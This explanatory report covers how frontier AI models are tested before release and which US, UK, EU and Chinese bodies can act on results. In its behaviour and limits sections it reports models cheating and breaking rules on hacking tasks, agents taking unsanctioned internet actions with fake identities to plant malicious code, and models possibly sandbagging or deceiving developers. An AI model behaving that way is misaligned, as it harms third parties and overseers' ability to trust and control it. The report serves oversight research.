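# Who tests frontier AI models before release in the United States and China, and what follows from the lack of an empowered evaluator

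## What is a frontier model, and how is one tested before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, held the records for computer hacking that spring, but by December two models from its rival OpenAI were solving a much harder test. Frontier models write text and computer code. A model connected to software tools, called an agent, can work through a long task with little supervision. Their generality makes frontier models hard to judge, since the same skill at finding software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. Developers and some governments therefore look for dangerous capabilities before a model reaches the public, a practice called pre-deployment evaluation.

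A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and users send requests to the developer's service or an authorised host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open release lets users run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and lets researchers study its internal workings.

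Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters, called classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs. They also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and ban offenders. The developer of a closed model can use all of these safeguards, and can also tighten the filters or withdraw the model after release. If a developer publishes the weights, only the trained refusals remain, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse them easily.

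### The steps of an evaluation

There is no settled procedure for testing a frontier model before release. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced its draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Even so, published evaluations follow roughly the same order.

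The evaluator starts by choosing a risk, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST's draft tells evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. NIST warns that claims about an AI system often do not match what the test measured. It gives the example of going from "answers maths problems accurately" to "can reason mathematically". Similarly, a model that answers exam questions about hacking may or may not be able to break into a network.

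Evaluators then give the model tasks that stand in for the risk. For hacking, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of text. UK AISI has 96 such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems that a data analyst with little security experience could solve to problems for specialists with ten years in the field. In biology and chemistry, AISI began with written questions. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and AISI found that models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up in chemistry. Because laboratory work requires more than knowledge, AISI also tests whether a model can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

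Another kind of test, the uplift study, measures people. UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers, and for *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* RAND ran a randomised controlled trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges. An uplift study comes closer to the harm that worries governments, but it is slow: this one ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and developers do not wait five months between models. The method is young, too. NIST published its first draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

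A model in its public form will decline many of these tasks, and evaluators can't judge its ability from a refusal. They therefore seek a version with its refusals reduced or its filters off, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. UK AISI works "under deliberately permissive conditions" (*Incident Report*, August 2026), with some safety filters disabled and, until that summer, with access to the open internet. Safeguards sometimes fail, and a government planning for that needs to know what the model can do without them.

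Then the evaluator tries to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word, and a higher token limit gives them more room to reason, make mistakes and try again. When UK AISI tracks progress over time, it allows only 2.5 million tokens for each narrow task so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms, and it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. In its longer simulations it allows 100 million, and performance is still rising when models reach that limit, so a low score can simply mean that the evaluator stopped early.

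Evaluators then need something to compare the score with, ideally a threshold. This is a level of capability, set in advance, at which the developer or a government has committed to adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model. Much public testing has no such threshold. UK AISI, for example, compares models with human experts and earlier models, and it has no power to decide whether a model is released.

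Evaluators test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. They leave the protections on and try to get past them, for instance by rewording a forbidden request or wrapping it in an innocent story. UK AISI measured what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do in a cyberattack and separately examined the measures meant to keep malicious users from that ability, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to offer than a weaker model with poor ones, so neither result alone is enough to judge a model's safety.

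The last step is the report. To be usable, it must give the test conditions along with the score, because the score's meaning depends on each of them. UK AISI reported, for example, that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in UK AISI's own collection.

Behaviour here means what a model does unasked, while capability and safeguards concern what it does when somebody asks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, lists "propensity evaluations" as a separate type in its July 2026 guidance. These measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way, whatever its skill. UK AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on its hacking tasks, and all five took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, as The Decoder reported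 in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

UK AISI also ran into the problem by accident. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and one had invented false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

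Evidence about behaviour is harder to interpret than evidence about capability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, because models can act differently when they detect a test. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) also raises this point.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that UK AISI built for its tests, with about 20 machines divided among four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model already has access to the network when the test begins.

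In April 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step cyberattack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

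The doubling from 3 to 6 successes could be partly luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 11% to 60% for 3 out of 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10, and those ranges overlap a good deal. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. The exact rate matters less for an attacker who can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

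A real attacker can seldom try again, though, because failed attempts set off alarms. The Last Ones had no defenders and lacked defensive software that companies often run, and a model faced no penalty for triggering an alert. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could, when directed to, attack small and weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had gained access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, argues that realistic tests now need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build.

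UK AISI has since partly addressed this with Zero Energy, a network that has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no attack route planted by its builders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

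Chance is no longer a serious explanation for counts like these. The remaining doubts are about how closely the network resembled a real one. The machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI responded to what it detected, and UK AISI had switched off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. A router fault also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off throughout, so the result describes the models' ability rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity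 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first. They hold the weights, can test during training, and know the model better than anyone outside. Some also bring in outside evaluators. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The European Commission has also hired METR to help regulators spot signs that a model is escaping human oversight. Governments also test models. UK AISI, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the ten members of the NAAIMES network, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not China.

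One reason not to rely on the developer alone is that the company that chooses the risks, writes the tasks and sets the threshold loses revenue if it has to delay a release. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which says that commercial incentives can feed a race to the bottom and make the risks worse. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, an opinion piece, similarly complains that the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. Neither piece proves that a developer has distorted a test result, but both describe a conflict of interest that in most industries would be enough to justify an independent check.

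The more practical reason is that a government tester can compare models from different companies, if the companies cooperate. A developer can measure its new model against its old ones, but it cannot normally get a rival's model with the filters off. When Anthropic made its claims for Mythos Preview, UK AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare the model directly with its predecessors, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out in *That Mythos moment*. American agencies' voluntary practices of October 2026 for handling incidents during training and evaluation likewise include the use of independent external auditors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

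Outside testers are also limited, because they depend on the developer for access to a closed model and to the version with its refusals reduced. And a finding changes nothing unless someone can act on it. UK AISI can publish a warning but cannot delay a release. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026) has experience with secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, but its guidance is voluntary. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) assesses and registers generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public, but its checks deal mostly with content. Who in either capital can both run a test like The Last Ones and act on the result?

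## What does a public body need in order to judge a model before release?

An evaluator needs the means to test a model, such as access to it and staff who can run the test. It also needs things that determine whether the result changes anything, such as legal power. Most of these needs appear in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which goes through OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law clause by clause. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked what somebody would have to build before each clause could work. The answer was often a method or an institution that does not exist yet.

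### Running the tests

A public body needs access to a model before release, because afterward it can describe a danger but not prevent it. According to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, five months after the company's first Mythos announcement, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. A public body also needs a version that refuses fewer requests, since the public version alone would not show what the model can do if its safeguards fail.

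Specialist staff are probably the hardest thing to get. Khan writes that the necessary experience barely exists outside the companies that build frontier models, and that special hiring rules would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap. An agency without such people would have to rely on published benchmarks and the developer's explanations. Recruiting from the companies creates a conflict of interest, because an official may have to judge a former or future employer. Khan therefore recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

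Khan worries less about computing power, since an evaluator only runs a model and does not train it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a dozen successful attacks on the Zero Energy network would cost only about $2,000. But UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agency has to repeat dozens of tasks, with generous token limits, for every new model. If it runs short of money, it will stop testing early, and the low score will look like evidence that the model is safe.

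The agency also needs secure facilities, partly because a copy of the model with its safeguards off would be valuable to a thief. When reporters asked the European Commission in May 2026 how it would guard access to such a model, its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Some tests are also classified. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has worked with government laboratories under Top Secret conditions to check whether Anthropic's models could help nuclear or radiological weapons spread, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An office without clearance couldn't do this work because it couldn't know which of the model's answers were right.

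Biology, chemistry and cyber operations pose the same difficulty. A tester who knows models but has never worked in a laboratory may mistake a useless protocol for a dangerous one, or the reverse. Governments employ people who could tell the difference, but bringing them into an evaluation requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that Khan says do not exist in usable form in the United States. Khan suspects that sharing the intelligence may be much harder than gathering it.

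A public body also needs enough time with the model. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary federal review, encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. That is enough for automated hacking tests, which run for hours, but much too short for an uplift study like RAND's, which took about five months. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release the model without penalty if the agency missed its deadline. Khan points out that this rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead.

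### Making the result count

Without a stated threshold, an agency has no rule for acting on a test score, so it must negotiate over every bad result. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal makes evaluations, liability and whistleblower protections depend on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Agreeing on a definition can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

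A government also has to decide which models to test, and the obvious measures become outdated quickly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1, which did better the longer it was allowed to reason, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem, but the agency must then test a model at least briefly to decide whether it needs a full evaluation.

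If the evaluator can't block a release, somebody else decides whether to act on its warnings. Khan describes OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator could only recommend changes, as in effect "a well-funded government red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) attached to a disclosure rule. The developer could still face lawsuits if the model did serious harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Khan also grants that the plan avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its users. A legislature that wanted a power to block releases could reduce the danger of a single censor by giving the evaluator's findings to a separate body with the power to decide, provided that body had to respond to them.

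The evaluator has to be independent of the companies, or it may end up measuring what they want measured. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal testing centre, CAISI, would develop its methods with developers. Khan accepts that the centre needs their knowledge but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. The proposal also relies on private auditors paid by the developers. Khan doubts that this is necessary, because the United States has only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly. The evaluator also needs independence from politicians, since a government that wants its country's companies to win has a reason to prefer a reassuring report.

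Finally, an evaluator needs a duty to publish. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model reports, and without them outsiders can't tell whether the results were good or terrible. Full publication is also risky, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help the next attacker. Khan's proposal for developers' safety reports would also suit a public evaluator: publish a redacted version, file the complete one confidentially with a regulator, and appoint somebody to settle disputes over what to leave out.

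### The expertise-authority gap

Neither the United States nor China has combined these in one body. The Asia Society's July 2026 analysis lists five functions a government needs for dealing with frontier AI, and finds that the functions each country has are spread across several bodies.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
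| National-security review | National Security Agency and the civilian cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the state planning commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department, with the Treasury | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Political authorisation | The President and the White House | Xi Jinping and the top party leadership |

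Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap, in which the people who know most about testing models often lack power, while the agencies with power lack the specialised ability to test. A security agency may know a great deal about foreign hackers but be unable to judge whether a benchmark score is meaningful. The analysis describes power over the release of frontier models as practically non-existent in Washington. Even the nuclear agency, which has classified facilities and two years of experience with models, can't stop a release.

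The analysis was meant to explain why talks between Washington and Beijing might achieve little even if both leaders wanted them to succeed, so its list of functions includes diplomacy, which an agency doesn't need in order to judge a model. The list also has no separate category for release authority. In China the CAC, which handles online information and data, holds much of that power through its filing system, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five functions. Industrial policy belongs on the list because whoever delays a model has to weigh a possible harm against a certain loss to the company and its customers. When different offices handle these functions, the official who understands the test may be absent when someone makes that choice.

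### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI has most of what it needs to run the tests. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and receives £66 million a year, almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, who once led OpenAI's governance team, also advises the prime minister.

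UK AISI also gets models early. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and kept it from the public. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

It is harder to say how much UK AISI changes what developers do. AISI says its access lets it support companies' safety-related decisions, but it gives no example in describing its work. The best evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers therefore take the findings seriously enough to publish them. This doesn't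 prove that they strengthened a safeguard as a result, let alone that they would delay a profitable release.

UK AISI's lack of power may help it get access to models, because a company that shares one risks an unflattering report, but the report can't stop the release. Companies might be less open with a body that could block a release, which matters for any proposal to add that authority to the British arrangement.

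### The European Commission

The European Commission has the authority that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce its risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission may also bring in independent experts and ask for source code, according to its *Article 92*. Draft procedural rules would also let it request the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

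Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they do not have to wait for its approval before release. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its powers if those are not enough. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it is unclear how far it applies at that stage. Specialists therefore doubt that it covers the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if an escaped model affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

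The AI Office is also short of testers. In July 2026, it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. In a report, the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

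The office is buying some of the expertise it lacks. It issued a €9.08 million tender for help with risks including cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That sum is less than UK AISI receives in two months. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group working on weapons, which has three years to develop risk models, thresholds and evaluation tools, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. In September 2026, the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

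So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, and evaluating a model itself would be a further step, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November, it put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A public body therefore needs testers as well as the legal power to demand information, because companies can only hand over what they know.

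### What even a strong agency couldn't measure

Even an agency with more money and power would have trouble measuring the strongest models, because they are reaching the upper limits of existing tests. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR said in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so they can show that a model has passed the upper limit but not by how much. Two models have broken into UK AISI's Zero Energy in every completed run, so that test can't distinguish them from a stronger successor. An agency has to keep building harder tests, and the realistic ones, with human defenders, cost the most.

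Failing a test is also weaker evidence than passing one, because a failure may reflect a low token limit or a poor choice of tools rather than a lack of ability. A model that recognises a test could even fail on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 of preliminary evidence that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed by training, and noted that experts disputed what such experiments show about behaviour outside the laboratory. An agency can therefore be more confident when it calls a model dangerous than when it clears one. This is a problem for a body with release authority, since most of its decisions would presumably be clearances.

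A clearance can also go out of date even if the weights stay the same. Users connect a released model to other software, combine it with other models or give it more computing power for each answer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that a system's abilities increasingly come from these additions. The agency's verdict therefore covers the model only as tested on a given date, with a given set of tools and computing budget. OpenAI's proposal would require a new evaluation when a later version of a model passed certain thresholds. But if an outside programmer published a better tool for an old version, the developer would have no new version to submit.

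### Drugs, cars and banks

Supporters of stronger AI oversight borrow from regulators in other industries. Khan notes that Anthropic has proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power for the government to block or reverse a release. Drug approval is a similar model, and it addresses a conflict of interest that AI developers share. A drug company runs most of its own trials and earns nothing from the product until it goes on sale, so a regulator examines the data and can refuse approval. The burden of proof lies with the company. If the US Food and Drug Administration misses its deadline for deciding on a new drug, the drug stays off the market, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the evaluator was late.

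The comparison with drug trials is weaker on what a trial can measure. A pill has the same composition in the trial and in the pharmacy, but what a model can do depends on the tools it is given. Researchers can count a drug's side effects in patients who take it as directed, while the AI harms that most worry governments come from deliberate misuse, and a sample of ordinary users would not reveal what a determined attacker could do. Drug trials also take years, and by then several newer models would have replaced the one under review.

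Crash tests look more like capability tests, since every car hits the same barrier and the public can compare the results. American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall. This arrangement is closer to the Commission's powers than drug licensing is. A recall works for a closed model, because its developer can switch it off, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

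Cars don't usually behave differently when tested, but Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. European regulators now also measure emissions on the road. An AI agency could similarly monitor a closed model in use, but only with the developer's records. It would have no such records for copies of an open-weight model running on private machines.

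Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a comparison with finance and insurance, where American regulators supervise companies because the products change too fast. They would apply the rules to any developer that spent more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power, a threshold that wouldn't have to be redrawn with every new training method. The rules could then cover things that no model test would catch, such as how a company protects its technical secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. They leave room for rules about models as well. Supervising a company doesn't settle whether a particular model is safe to release, so a government worried about one model would still have to test it.

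## Which American bodies test frontier models, and can any of them stop a release?

Several American agencies test frontier models, but none has a general legal power to stop a release. CAISI, which does most of the testing, can only advise. An executive order of June 2026 assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to measure how well models can hack, but it expressly does not authorise licensing. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026, it had to use export-control law.

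### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. The institute could not require companies to hand over their models, so it relied on agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

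On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement doesn't give the number completed before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions.

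The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and in classified facilities if necessary. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on national-security risks. The developer learns what the testers found and can fix it.

All of this depends on the companies' consent. A developer can decline to supply a model, supply only the public version, or release a model that tested badly. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Its staff are nevertheless well regarded, and include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on getting models to behave as intended.

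### Lost directors and halted reports

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned after a few months. In November, the head of NIST was still acting director.

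In June, about a week after Trump signed the executive order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements. Hindustan Times reports that some in the administration resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group. A national-security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

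OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more money and duties. Its chief global affairs officer said the centre was capable of sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI may well be sincere, but a developer also has a reason to prefer a tester that can only advise.

CAISI kept testing privately. But by 8 November it had not resumed its public reports, and its independence was in question, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more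 money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot detect a softened finding while the reports stay private.

CAISI is short of money in any case. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year and says its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets about eight times as much, while Transformer says almost six times. The difference seems to come from whether they count a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund. The loan is spread over two years and raises CAISI's 2026 funding from the $10 million Congress appropriates to about $15 million. UK AISI's £66 million is worth between $80 million and $90 million, roughly eight times the appropriation and six times the total with the loan.

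CAISI still contributes to some public work. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. A legitimate chemist might ask these questions, but the answers could also help someone make something harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), models usually answered even when they had identified a question as having a possible harmful use. This suggests that their refusals don't follow their own assessments of the risk. The test measures only written answers, not what a novice could do with them.

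NIST's November draft on uplift studies deals with that harder problem. Both publications describe methods that developers and other agencies can use. Neither includes CAISI's findings from testing a particular American model before release.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It deals almost entirely with hacking. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a certain threshold on it becomes a covered frontier model.

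The process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
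3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The government can get the model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, so it may see the model well over a month before the public does. But the order sets no minimum. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

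The lobbying firm BGR noted another important change from the draft, a new requirement to consult the commerce secretary. This gives Commerce, CAISI's parent department, a role in designing the benchmark and the framework. But the order doesn't name Commerce among those the NSA director consults about covered status, so CAISI's testers, the most experienced in the government, have no guaranteed part in that decision.

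The order mainly gives defenders a head start. Hospitals and banks, for example, want to repair any flaws a new model can find in their software before criminals get a similar model. Another section sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing repairs. The order doesn't say what should happen if the tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release at all.

The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The NSA therefore can't use the order to make its benchmark a condition of release. The clause limits only the authority that officials can draw from that section. The order's general provisions preserve agencies' powers under other laws, including export control, and Congress could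 still pass a licensing law.

Even so, some in the industry and in government see the start of a licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture". This seems right, because an agency with a benchmark, a threshold and a routine for receiving models would already have much of what it needed if Congress later made review compulsory. A company might also hesitate to refuse a government that buys its products. As of August, though, the administration had not publicly confirmed any link between participation and federal funding or contracts, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

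The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the NSA's mistakes. If the benchmark missed an important hacking skill, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and nobody outside the agencies would know. The order also selects models only by their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

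### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had finished the framework on time but had not published it. The text was still secret in early November. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out.

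The participating companies know more. According to a Politico report summarised by Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft and persuaded the White House not to interfere with their comparisons of model versions during development. On 4 August, White House staff briefed selected companies on the final version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not intend to release it to anyone else.

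Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and that officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. Before the August briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the framework mainly changed who was in charge of testing.

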